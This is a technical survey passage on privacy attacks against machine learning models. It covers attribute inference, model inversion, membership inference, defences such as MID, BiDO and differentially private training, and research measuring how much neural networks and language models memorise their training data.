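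### When the attacker's other facts are unreliable

An attacker who has the wrong age or weight for someone may draw the wrong conclusion about the hidden feature. Parity is the extreme case. Suppose there are $k$ other features, and the attacker's information about each is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the rest. Every mistake reverses the attacker's conclusion, so the attacker is right only when the number of mistakes is even. The probability of that is

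$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(1-2e)^k$$

With an error rate of 5%, the attacker is right 95% of the time if there is one other feature, 80% if there are five and 56% if there are twenty. When many features strongly influence the output, uncertainty about some of them makes the others harder to infer, an effect Wu and colleagues call invertibility interference.

To cover other functions, they use a quantity called stable influence. Let $D_i f(x)$ be 1 if changing feature $i$ from no to yes changes the output from no to yes, $-1$ if it changes the output from yes to no, and 0 if it makes no difference. If $x$ is the true record and $z$ the attacker's imperfect version of it, the stable influence is

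$$\mathrm{Inf}_i^{(\rho)}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_i f(x)\,D_i f(z)\big], \qquad \rho = 1-2e$$

An attacker who treats the imperfect record as correct succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Inf}_i^{(\rho)}$. The attacker is right when the feature moves the output in the same direction in both records, wrong when it moves the output in opposite directions, and right half the time otherwise.

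Stable influence describes how well this particular attacker does, and a more careful one can sometimes do better. For the majority of three with a 5% error rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 72.6%. But an attacker who ignores the other two features and guesses that the hidden answer matches the output is right 75% of the time, the same as if there were no errors.

Guessing from the output alone also works for any yes-or-no model in which the hidden feature can push the output in only one direction. If all combinations of features are equally likely, this achieves the full accuracy of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Inf}_i$, however bad the attacker's other information is. Interference therefore hinders attackers mainly when other features can reverse the hidden feature's effect, as in parity. In a linear model such as the warfarin regression, a gene variant always shifts the predicted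 dose by the same amount, so mistakes about other features make the variant harder to infer but don't reverse its effect.

### One bit between layers

An attacker who can look inside a model may see an intermediate result that depends on the hidden feature more strongly than the final output does. For example, one layer might compute whether a patient carries a variant, and a later layer might take a majority vote of that answer and two others. The attacker could then infer whether the patient carries the variant with 75% accuracy from the final output, but with 100% accuracy from the first layer's answer.

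Wu and colleagues asked how much an attacker could learn if each layer passed only a single bit to the next. Their attacker knows half of a person's data but not the other half, which consists of $n$ bits, and wants to answer a yes-or-no question about the whole record. They prove that, for any such question, someone can build a model that lets the attacker answer it correctly for everyone.

The construction has $2^n$ pairs of layers, one for each possible value of the hidden half. The first layer in a pair sends a 1 if the hidden half has that pair's value, and a 0 otherwise. An attacker who finds the 1 knows the entire hidden half and can work out the answer.

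This proves that narrow connections between layers don't by themselves limit leakage, but it is little evidence of how much ordinary networks leak. With 20 hidden bits, the model would need about two million layers. The attacker must also look in the right place, and most of the information comes from where the 1 appears rather than from the bit itself.

### Why training patients can be more exposed than others

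*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines attribute advantage as the attacker's success rate on training records minus the success rate on records drawn from the general population. This difference shows whether a model reveals more about the people it was trained on than about anyone else, which the two-world comparison doesn't show.

They derive a formula for warfarin-type attacks under simplifying assumptions. The hidden feature has two equally likely values, and switching between them always changes the model's prediction by the same amount, $\tau$, which represents influence. The model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation $\sigma_S$ on the training data and $\sigma_D$ on the population. An overfitted model is more accurate on its training data than on new data, so $\sigma_S$ is smaller than $\sigma_D$.

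The attacker chooses the value whose prediction is closer to the person's true outcome. This fails only if the model's error is larger than $\tau/2$ in the direction of the wrong value, so the attacker succeeds with probability $\Phi(\tau/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The attribute advantage is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_S}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_D}\right)$$

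The table gives the results for a model whose errors are twice as large on new people as on its training data.

| $\tau$, as a multiple of $\sigma_S$ | Success on training records | Success on the population | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 1 | 69% | 60% | 9 points |
| 3 | 93% | 77% | 16 points |
| 8 | 100% | 98% | 2 points |

When the feature has no effect on the prediction, the attacker can only guess its value, for both training records and new ones. When the effect is much larger than the model's errors in both groups, the attacker is almost always right about both. The attacker's accuracy differs most between the groups when the effect is large enough to stand out from the errors on training records but not from the larger errors on new ones. Yeom and colleagues describe this as influence and overfitting being "in balance".

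A small difference doesn't mean that people's privacy is safe. In the last row, people in the training data face almost no extra risk, but only because the attacker can infer the feature for nearly everybody.

Yeom and colleagues tested the attack on 4,819 warfarin patients, and its advantage grew as they made the model overfit more. They also tried it on a model that predicted people's ratings of one film from which of 17,769 other films they had rated. The attack did not reveal whether someone had rated a particular film, perhaps because each of so many features has very little effect on the prediction. They could not vary influence and overfitting separately on the film data, so this experiment doesn't test the predicted peak.

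They also built an attack from membership inference. It completes the record with each possible value of the hidden feature and tests which version looks like a training record. On the warfarin data, this worked better than inferring the gene directly.

*On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2021) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about such attacks. In tests on three datasets, membership inference could not distinguish a training record from a very similar record outside the training set, so it could not identify the exact value of a missing feature. Attackers could still infer values close to the true one. The two results may be compatible, because changing a gene that strongly affects the dose makes the model's outputs for the two versions of the record quite different.

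### What a model reveals about everyone

The warfarin attack worked almost as well on patients outside the training data. It beat the baseline for the gene VKORC1 by about 22 points on the training patients, and was only three points less accurate on the others. So most of the leakage came from the relationship the model had learned between the gene and the dose, which holds for patients in general.

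*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) argues that if a model works on new people, its creator can't prevent this kind of inference. A correlation between visible traits and a disease holds for the whole population, so the model exposes people whose data its creator never had. Wu (2016), in *A Study of Stability in Data Privacy*, imagines a perfect model derived from first principles, without training data. It has no training records to leak, but an attacker can still invert it.

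The same thought experiment shows why differential privacy is not designed to stop these attacks. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single person's record can change the model much, and a model built without any records meets that condition perfectly.

Fredrikson and colleagues found that a large amount of noise protected the warfarin patients. With a strict privacy setting, the attack on VKORC1 beat the baseline by only five points and was no more accurate on training patients than on others. But this was probably because the noise obscured the relationship between gene and dose, which also makes the model useful. In simulated clinical trials, models with this much noise raised the risk of death and other serious harm to as much as 1.26 times the risk from giving every patient the same starting dose.

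Whether a model's knowledge of the population helps an attacker depends on how much the attacker already knows. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) compared attacks with imputation, which fills in a missing value from the rest of the record using statistics about similar people, without using the target model. On census records, imputation inferred race correctly 82% of the time, and always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time. The confidence-based attack of Mehnaz and colleagues was right only 6% of the time, because it ignores how common each value is. An improved attack that combined the model's confidence with imputation's statistics reached 83%, so the model added almost nothing to imputation.

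The model was more useful to attackers who knew little about the population. In another experiment, Jayaraman and Evans had attackers pick the 100 people in a set of Texas hospital records who were most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows the share of these picks that were correct, by how many other records from the same population the attacker had.

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
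|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the three methods were about equally accurate. With 50, imputation was no better than picking patients at random (about 28% were Hispanic), but the white-box attack was still right half the time. It finds the neurons whose activity is most closely related to the hidden attribute, and the attacker needs only a few example records to do this.

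The model therefore substituted for population statistics that the attacker lacked. *Correlation inference attacks against machine learning models* (2021) shows that attackers can extract such statistics directly. Its attack recovers correlations between a model's input features, then uses them to infer individuals' missing values.

Jayaraman and Evans found that neither differentially private training nor removing the most vulnerable records from the training set reduced the risk from their white-box attack. Both defences limit what the model learns from particular people, but the attack exploits patterns that many people share.

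## Do more accurate models, or models more dependent on their data, leak more?

A classifier that recognises new photographs of a person has learned something about how that person looks in general, and an attacker may be able to recover it. If so, more accurate models should leak more. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) formalised this idea as a theorem and introduced GMI, the first attack to search with a generator.

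### The predictive-power theorem

The theorem divides each input into a sensitive part $x_s$, such as the eyes and nose in a photograph, and the rest, $x_r$, which the attacker knows. For a person with label $y$, the predictive power of the sensitive part under a model $f$ is

$$U_f(x_r,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(y\mid X_s,x_r)-\log p_f(y\mid x_r)\big]$$

The average is over the actual distribution of the sensitive part among people with this label and these other features. The first term is the log-probability the model assigns to the right label given the whole input, and the second is the log-probability it assigns to that label without the sensitive part.

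The attacker knows $y$, $x_r$ and the model, and works out how probable each sensitive value is by Bayes' rule:

$$p_f(x_s\mid y,x_r)=\frac{p_f(y\mid x_s,x_r)\;p(x_s\mid x_r)}{p_f(y\mid x_r)}$$

This requires $p(x_s\mid x_r)$, the frequency of each sensitive value among people with the same other features. The theorem assumes the attacker can estimate it well, for example from public data.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the attacker's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero when they agree exactly. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule and averaging over the true values gives the attacker's divergence:

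$$D_f = D_0 - U_f(x_r,y)$$

Here $D_0$ is the divergence for an attacker who knows only $p(x_s\mid x_r)$ and ignores the model. It is the same for every model, so a model with more predictive power always gives the attacker better probabilities.

A model that predicts probabilities more accurately doesn't always help an attacker guess more accurately. Suppose half of a clinic's patients carry a gene variant, and a disease affects 90% of carriers and 10% of the others. The attacker knows that a patient has the disease and wants to know whether the patient is a carrier. The table compares three models that predict the disease from the gene.

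| Predicted risk, carriers / others | Predictive power | Divergence | Attacker's best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.368 | 0 | 90% |
| 99% / 1% | 0.224 | 0.144 | 90% |
| 60% / 40% | 0.142 | 0.226 | 90% |

All three models predict the disease for carriers and no disease for everyone else, so all three are 90% accurate. An attacker who must give a single answer guesses "carrier" each time and does equally well with any of the models. The models differ only in how well the attacker can judge the risk of being wrong.

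For faces, the amount leaked depends heavily on what the attacker is assumed to know already. A classifier of 530 people also assigns every stranger to one of them, so across all faces it gives the label "Alice" an average probability of roughly 1/530. By Bayes' rule, learning the label can then make any face at most about 530 times as probable as before. That is enough to single out Alice if the attacker starts with the right distribution over those 530 people's photographs, but an attacker who starts from public photographs of strangers is still left with a huge number of faces that the model would also label "Alice".

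A single feature's predictive power can also fall without making the model less accurate. Goldsteen, Ezov and Farkash (2020), in *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training*, trained decision trees and related models to rely less on sensitive features, for example by limiting how many questions in a tree could use them. On the marriage survey from the 2015 attacks, age and children were the most important features. In some cases the models could stop using one of them with no loss of accuracy, probably because other answers carried much the same information. Accuracy dropped sharply when the models relied less on some other features. Goldsteen and colleagues report that inversion attacks on less important features succeeded less often.

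But a feature's importance to the model does not always predict how accurately an attack can infer it. They describe an earlier experiment by Fredrikson and colleagues in which placing the sensitive feature at the top of the tree gave the most accurate model but made the attack much less accurate.

### Accuracy and leakage in trained networks

To test the theorem, Zhang and colleagues measured a model's predictive power as its accuracy on complete inputs minus its accuracy without the sensitive part. They raised it by using more training images per class, dropout (switching off random neurons during training) or batch normalisation (rescaling a network's internal signals). GMI generally worked better against models with more predictive power, whatever their architecture. Its attack accuracy was 28% against a VGG16 face classifier, 44% against ResNet-152 and 46% against face.evoLVe, the most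 advanced of the three.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of predictive power, because dropout and batch normalisation also change the gradients the attacker follows, and the three face classifiers differ in design as well as accuracy. Qiu and colleagues later varied predictive power within one architecture, ResNet-152, and most attacks again did better as predictive power rose. The trend was steadier for recent attacks such as PLG-MI and Plug-and-Play than for GMI and KED-MI, so some of the earlier irregularity probably came from weak attacks.

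Stopping training early is a simpler way to get a less accurate model from the same photographs and architecture. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, did this with a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub. Stopping early lowered the model's accuracy from 95.8% to 91.7% and the Plug-and-Play attack's accuracy from 88% to 63%. For a ResNet-18, model accuracy fell from 95.0% to 89.0% and attack accuracy from 90% to 62%.

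Models of similar accuracy can still leak very different amounts. The defence TL-DMI takes a network pre-trained on public images and trains only its later layers on the private photographs. With it, a ResNet-152 was 91.1% accurate, about the same as the one whose training stopped early, but the Plug-and-Play attack reached only 19.0%.

The theorem describes an attacker who makes perfect use of the model's probabilities, so a real attack can score low because it missed something. That is at least partly true here, since IF-GMI, the successor to Plug-and-Play, reached 42.0% against the same TL-DMI network. But it reached 88.6% against the network whose training was stopped early, so a wide gap between the two networks remains.

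### Why overfitting helps membership inference more than inversion

Membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training set, works better on overfitted models. *ML-DOCTOR* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compared it with model inversion on 20 classifiers built from five architectures and four sets of small images. Inversion tended to work better on the less overfitted classifiers.

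The table gives their results for the simplest architecture, with two convolutional layers. Both attackers had white-box access and extra images similar to the training data. The inversion attack was GMI. The classes are broad categories, such as race in UTKFace or type of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, so a reconstruction shows a typical member of the class, not a particular person.

| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy on new images | Membership inference accuracy | Inversion attack accuracy |
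|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 51.7% | 82.3% | 35.3% |
| CelebA (facial attributes) | 70.7% | 72.1% | 69.3% |
| UTKFace (race) | 81.8% | 66.0% | 91.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.3% | 58.0% | 58.6% |

Every classifier was 100% accurate on its training images, so the least overfitted ones were also the most accurate on new images. The trend therefore agrees with the predictive-power theorem, except on Fashion-MNIST. Liu and colleagues suspect that the generator caused this exception, because generators of that type are better at producing faces than clothes.

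The trend is weak evidence about overfitting, because most of the variation in overfitting came from differences between the datasets. UTKFace has only four classes, so a random image would count as a success about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth for STL10. An evaluator trained on STL10 may also reject good reconstructions, since none of the five architectures exceeded 59% accuracy on new STL10 images. When Liu and colleagues instead increased the training of the same models from 10 to 100 passes through the data, membership inference improved but inversion hardly changed.

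The difference between the two attacks is clearer with differential privacy. Training the simple network on CelebA with it reduced membership inference from 72.1% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing, but reduced inversion only from 69.3% to 64.0%.

Membership inference relies on a difference between the model's outputs for training images and for new ones, such as higher confidence on the training images. Class reconstruction relies on the features that images of a class have in common, which new images of that class also share. A model that had learned only these common features would therefore give membership inference no difference to detect, but would still reveal much of what class reconstruction needs.

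This also resolves an apparent conflict with Yeom and colleagues, who found that overfitting increases the risk to people in the training data. They measured that risk as the gap between the attacker's success on training records and on other people's records. Overfitting can widen this gap without making people in the training data easier to attack, because the model becomes less informative about everyone else.

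Zhang and colleagues add that Yeom's attacker already knows how features and labels are related in the population. In Zhang's setting, that relationship is the secret the attacker wants to learn.

### Defences that penalise dependence

Some defenders try to weaken the link between a network's inputs and its internal representations or outputs. The usual measure of such a link is mutual information:

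$$I(X;Z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(X,Z)}{p(X)\,p(Z)}\right]$$

where $X$ is the input and $Z$ is whatever the network computes from it. Mutual information is the average amount that $Z$ reveals about $X$, and it is zero only if the two are independent. It is very hard to compute for photographs, so defences rely on approximations.

MID, a defence from 2020, adds random noise to the features just before the classifier's last layer. It also adds a term to the training loss that approximates the mutual information between these features and the input photograph. Training then favours features that carry little information about the photograph beyond what is needed to predict its label.

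BiDO, from 2022, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which is easier to calculate. It compares pairs of examples:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde k(X,X')\,\tilde l(Z,Z')\big]$$

Here $(X,Z)$ and $(X',Z')$ are two independent examples. The centred kernel $\tilde k$ measures how similar two images are relative to the average, and $\tilde l$ does the same for two representations. HSIC is large when similar images also have similar representations. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if $X$ and $Z$ are independent.

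BiDO adds two terms to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$, using representations $Z_j$ from several points in the network:

$$\mathcal{L}+\lambda_x\sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_j)-\lambda_y\sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(Z_j,Y)$$

The first penalises dependence on the image. The second rewards dependence on the label $Y$, so that the classifier still works.

Torp and colleagues checked whether successful defences lower HSIC. They used BiDO's code to measure it after each of ResNet-152's four main blocks of layers, and attacked each network with Plug-and-Play. In the low-HSIC version of BiDO, $\lambda_x$ is 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05 and $\lambda_y$ is zero instead of 0.5. They attacked 75 of the 530 people for that version and all 530 for the others.

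| Network | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy | HSIC after blocks 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.8% | 88.2% | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 71.5, 72.6, 72.8, 62.0 |
| BiDO, usual settings | 92.8% | 78.0% | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 |
| BiDO, low-HSIC version | 94.0% | 81.5% | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 |

TL-DMI gave by far the most protection in this group and left HSIC almost unchanged. BiDO is meant to reduce HSIC, but its usual settings raised it. When the researchers lowered HSIC in the first three blocks, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. They conclude that reducing a model's dependence on its training data does not make the data private.

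The ResNet-18 results suggest that a ceiling on the HSIC estimate doesn't explain why the values are so close. After the third block, HSIC was only 37.8 without a defence, so the estimate had room to register a difference. With TL-DMI it was barely lower, at 36.3, although attack accuracy fell from 90.1% to 24.0%.

A more serious doubt is whether the low-HSIC version of BiDO depends less on its inputs at all. Its HSIC rises from 1.3 after the second block to 71.8 after the fourth. But each block works only from the output of the block before it, so a later block can't contain more information about the photograph than an earlier one. Any information about the photograph in the fourth block must already be in the second, in a form that this estimate of HSIC hardly registers. The experiment is good evidence that lowering HSIC is a poor defence, but it doesn't show that the network became less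 dependent on its inputs, so it can't show what effect less dependence would have.

Other results suggest that these defences protect models partly by making them less accurate. Qiu and colleagues ran Plug-and-Play against a ResNet-152 with 98.5% accuracy, and the attack had a 97.2% success rate. With MID, BiDO or a transfer-learning defence like TL-DMI, the models stayed above 95% accuracy and the attack's success rate was still 96.8% to 100%. They then repeated the test on less accurate models.

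| Defence | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 68.6% |
| MID | 88.2% | 56.8% |
| BiDO | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Transfer learning | 89.2% | 31.6% |

Qiu and colleagues infer that leakage is strongly correlated with accuracy. Lower accuracy may explain most of the protection that MID and BiDO gave in their tests, but transfer learning roughly halved the attack's success at about the same accuracy as those two defences.

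### Training on 2% of the pixels

Torp and colleagues also tried removing most of the data before training. They placed a layer of adjustable weights in front of a network, one for each colour value of each pixel, and penalised the weights during training. The weights of the less useful pixels fell to zero. They then discarded this network, deleted the same pixels from every FaceScrub photograph, and trained a new network on what remained.

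The table compares these networks with ones that trained on complete photographs but stopped early, to bring their accuracy to a similar level.

| Network | Pixels deleted | Model accuracy | Plug-and-Play | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 97.8% | 91.0% | 59.2% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-152, stopped early | None | 91.7% | 63.4% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.2% | 89.2% | 54.6% | 79.7% |
| ResNet-18, stopped early | None | 89.0% | 62.0% | 89.7% |

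Deleting nearly all the pixels therefore gave little protection beyond that from the loss of accuracy, although the 10-point gap for ResNet-18 under IF-GMI suggests it helped somewhat. The comparison is more trustworthy than the percentages, since they all come from the kind of evaluator that often counts poor likenesses as matches.

The result shows that an attacker can recover pixels a model hasn't seen, but it doesn't show that leakage continues without dependence on the data. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so deleting 97.8% leaves about 1,100. That is about as many as in a 33 by 33 thumbnail, and slightly more than in the images that Liu and colleagues used. Neighbouring pixels in a face are usually similar, so the remaining pixels contain a lot of information about the deleted ones.

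The researchers had also used the private photographs to choose the remaining pixels, keeping those that best distinguished the 530 people. These are likely to be the pixels an attacker needs, and the new network still depended heavily on them. Deleting the same number of pixels at random would show how much the selection matters.

Neither HSIC nor the share of pixels a model has seen predicts how much it leaks. Torp and colleagues also found that networks that had memorised randomly labelled photographs resisted the attack. Their explanation is that defences such as TL-DMI make a model rely on patterns that people can't see, and they report that accuracy on slightly altered images predicts leakage better than ordinary accuracy does.

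### Reconstruction bounds and the unbiased attacker

Some researchers have tried to prove limits on reconstruction that hold for a whole class of attacks. They treat one pixel of a training photograph as an unknown number $z$. Training involves randomness, so each value of $z$ leads to a range of possible trained models $h$, with probabilities $p(h\mid z)$. The Fisher information measures how sharply these probabilities respond to a small change in the pixel:

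$$J(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\log p(h\mid z)\right)^{2}\right]$$

A classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, then limits any estimate $\hat z$ that the attacker computes from the model, provided that the estimate is unbiased:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{J(z)}$$

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many training runs equals the true value, whatever that value is. If the pixel hardly affects the trained model, $J(z)$ is close to zero and any unbiased estimate must have a very large variance. A deleted pixel has no effect on the trained model, so $J(z)$ is exactly zero and the bound is infinite, which in theory means perfect privacy.

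No unbiased estimate of a deleted pixel exists. The trained models would be the same whether the pixel was black or white, so no calculation from them can average to the right answer in both cases. The bound is therefore true, but it applies only to attacks that use an unbiased estimate, and no such attack is possible here.

Real attackers accept bias because it reduces their error. Suppose the deleted pixel lies on a cheek, between two pixels with brightnesses of 0.61 and 0.63. Guessing 0.62 will nearly always be close. The guess is biased, because it would still be 0.62 if the pixel belonged to a dark mole with a brightness of 0.2. For a biased estimate, the Cramér–Rao bound becomes

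$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)\;\ge\;\frac{\big(1+b'(z)\big)^2}{J(z)}$$

where $b(z)$ is the average error and $b'(z)$ is the rate at which it changes with $z$. A guess that ignores the pixel's true value has $b'(z)=-1$, so the numerator is zero and the bound no longer forces the variance to be large.

A generator guesses the whole face, and pulls every reconstruction towards faces that are common in its public training photographs. The attacker can get a detail such as a mole wrong and still produce a face that people recognise. A useful guarantee against this attack would have to account for what the attacker already knows about faces and limit how much the model adds.

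## Why do overparameterised networks memorise more, and does that help inversion?

A network that recognises Alice has learned features that most of her photographs share, but it may also have stored details of particular photographs. Larger networks have more room for such details. Researchers have rebuilt some training images from a network's weights alone. The stored details help an attacker who wants to recover individual training examples, but there is little sign that they help with class reconstruction.

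### Spare parameters can fit any labels

Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Each training example gives one equation for the weights to satisfy, so $n$ examples give $n$ equations in $p$ unknown weights. If $p$ is at least $n$ and no example is a linear combination of the others, some set of weights fits every label exactly, even if the labels are random.

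When $p$ is larger than $n$, infinitely many sets of weights fit. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, ends at the smallest of them, which has the form

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$th training example and $\alpha_i$ is a number that depends on all the examples and labels. Every training step adds multiples of the examples to the weights, so the finished weights are a weighted sum of the training data.

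Deep networks can also fit random labels, though they are not linear. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) cites an experiment in which networks reached more than 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with completely random labels. There was no rule to learn, so the networks must have memorised which label went with which photograph.

Memorising a picture's label takes far less information than storing the picture. With 530 classes, a random label contains about nine bits, while a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph contains about 1.2 million bits before compression.

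### Why accuracy can require memorisation

Feldman measures how far a network has memorised the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ by comparing training with and without that example:

$$\mathrm{mem}_i = \Pr\big[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained on } S\big] - \Pr\big[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained on } S \text{ without } i\big]$$

Here $S$ is the training set and $h$ is the trained network. A value near 1 means the network gets the label right only if it trained on that example. On average, this value equals the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data.

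Memorising labels can improve accuracy on new data because many datasets contain a long tail of rare cases. A collection of bird photographs may include just one kingfisher seen from behind. Remembering its label will help if such views make up one in every $n$ future photographs, but is useless if the view is so rare that it never comes up again. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a training method has to memorise both kinds of example to get the benefit.

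Feldman models data with 50,000 kinds of example, where the $i$th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common classes, failing to fit these examples adds about 7 percentage points to the error rate, and the lowest achievable error rate is about 15%.

Differentially private training limits how much a network can memorise about any one example, but it also lowers accuracy. In results that Feldman cites, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Some of that loss may occur because the noise added during training also makes common patterns harder to learn. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes later theory in which memorisation is also necessary for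 one-of-a-kind examples, but notes that it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

### Larger models and membership inference

*Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) proves that adding parameters to an already overparameterised linear regression makes membership inference easier. The attacker sees a record and the model's prediction for it, but not the true label.

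The model fits its training labels exactly, so its predictions for training records vary as much as the labels do. Its predictions for new records are closer to zero. The weights are a combination of the $n$ training records, and a new random record with many more than $n$ features is nearly perpendicular to all of them. If the model uses $p$ of the $D$ available features and the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variances for typical records are

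$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}} \approx n\left(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{1+\sigma^2-p/D}{p-n-1}\right), \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{train}} \approx 1+\sigma^2$$

The best attacker guesses that a prediction far from zero belongs to a training record. The table gives the formulas' results for 400 training records with 20,000 features and a noise variance of 1. Half of the records the attacker judges come from the training set.

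| Parameters | Standard deviation, new records | Standard deviation, training records | Best attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 0.47 | 1.41 | 74% |
| 20,000 | 0.20 | 1.41 | 87% |

Regularisation matters as well as size. Tan and colleagues also prove that ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, makes membership inference easier in this linear model. But *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (2022) reports that, with the right amount of regularisation, some wider neural networks can leak less about membership than narrower ones of equal accuracy. Neither result shows that anyone could reconstruct a record from the model, because membership inference starts from a record that the attacker already holds.

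### How much text language models repeat

Evidence that larger models reproduce more of their training data comes from language models. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. They gave each model the start of a passage from the training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of exact completions by about 19 percentage points.

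*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* tested whether larger models complete more passages only because they are better at guessing how a text continues. It gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection. GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and common or repetitive phrases. Most of GPT-Neo's correct completions were therefore memorised text.

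These percentages are much higher than they would be for typical training text, because the sample deliberately included many passages that occur often in the Pile. Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

Longer prompts also extracted more text. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450. Its parameters were the same both times, so the shorter prompts failed to extract much of the text it had stored. An attacker who doesn't have the 450 tokens before a private passage may also fail to extract it.

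### How many bits fit in a parameter

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store in total. A text takes fewer bits to encode with a model's help if the model gives it a higher probability. The number of bits saved measures how much information the model holds about the text.

Researchers trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits, and there are no patterns to learn. As the number of sequences grew, the total each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average amount memorised per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

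Real text contains patterns, so a model that lacks the capacity to memorise all its training data can learn what many texts have in common. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, models began to do this at about the point where the training data exceeded their capacity, and from then on they memorised less about each text. When the training set was large enough and had no duplicates, the models completed passages from it no more often than unseen passages, so memorisation no longer explained the successful extractions.

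How much a model memorises therefore depends on its size relative to its data. Membership inference against a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 96% when the model had trained on 19 million sequences, and 55% when it had trained on 171 million (random guessing scores 50%). Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise at most 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.002 bits per token. This estimate extrapolates from models with at most 20 million parameters, and the average is a poor guide to how much a model memorises of a passage that occurs a thousand times.

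Later estimates of capacity are lower, but they also grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers that memorised random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer that could memorise a given number of random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". The network's width (the length of each token's vector) had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

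Each new entity also added its own vector, which explains the apparent conflict with the proportional rule. At 49,920 facts, these vectors made up 99% of the parameters. With all parameters counted, the networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets. Basareh and colleagues also found that when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, networks needed far more width. Measured capacity is therefore a lower limit, because better training might fit more into the same network.

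### Solving for the training images

Even if a network has stored its training examples, an attacker needs a way to extract them. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) recovers training examples from small two-class image classifiers using only the weights and the range of valid pixel values.

Such a classifier computes one number, $\Phi(\theta; x)$, from an image $x$ and its weights $\theta$. The sign of this number is the predicted class, and the true label $y$ is 1 or $-1$. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by making its outputs larger, so the weights keep growing. Earlier theory had shown that the direction of the weights settles down, and that it then meets the standard conditions for a solution to a maximum-margin problem:

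$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every training image } i$$

This problem asks for the smallest weights that give every image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. One of the conditions, up to an overall scale, is

$$\theta=\lambda_1 g_1+\lambda_2 g_2+\dots+\lambda_n g_n,\qquad \text{with no } \lambda_i \text{ negative}$$

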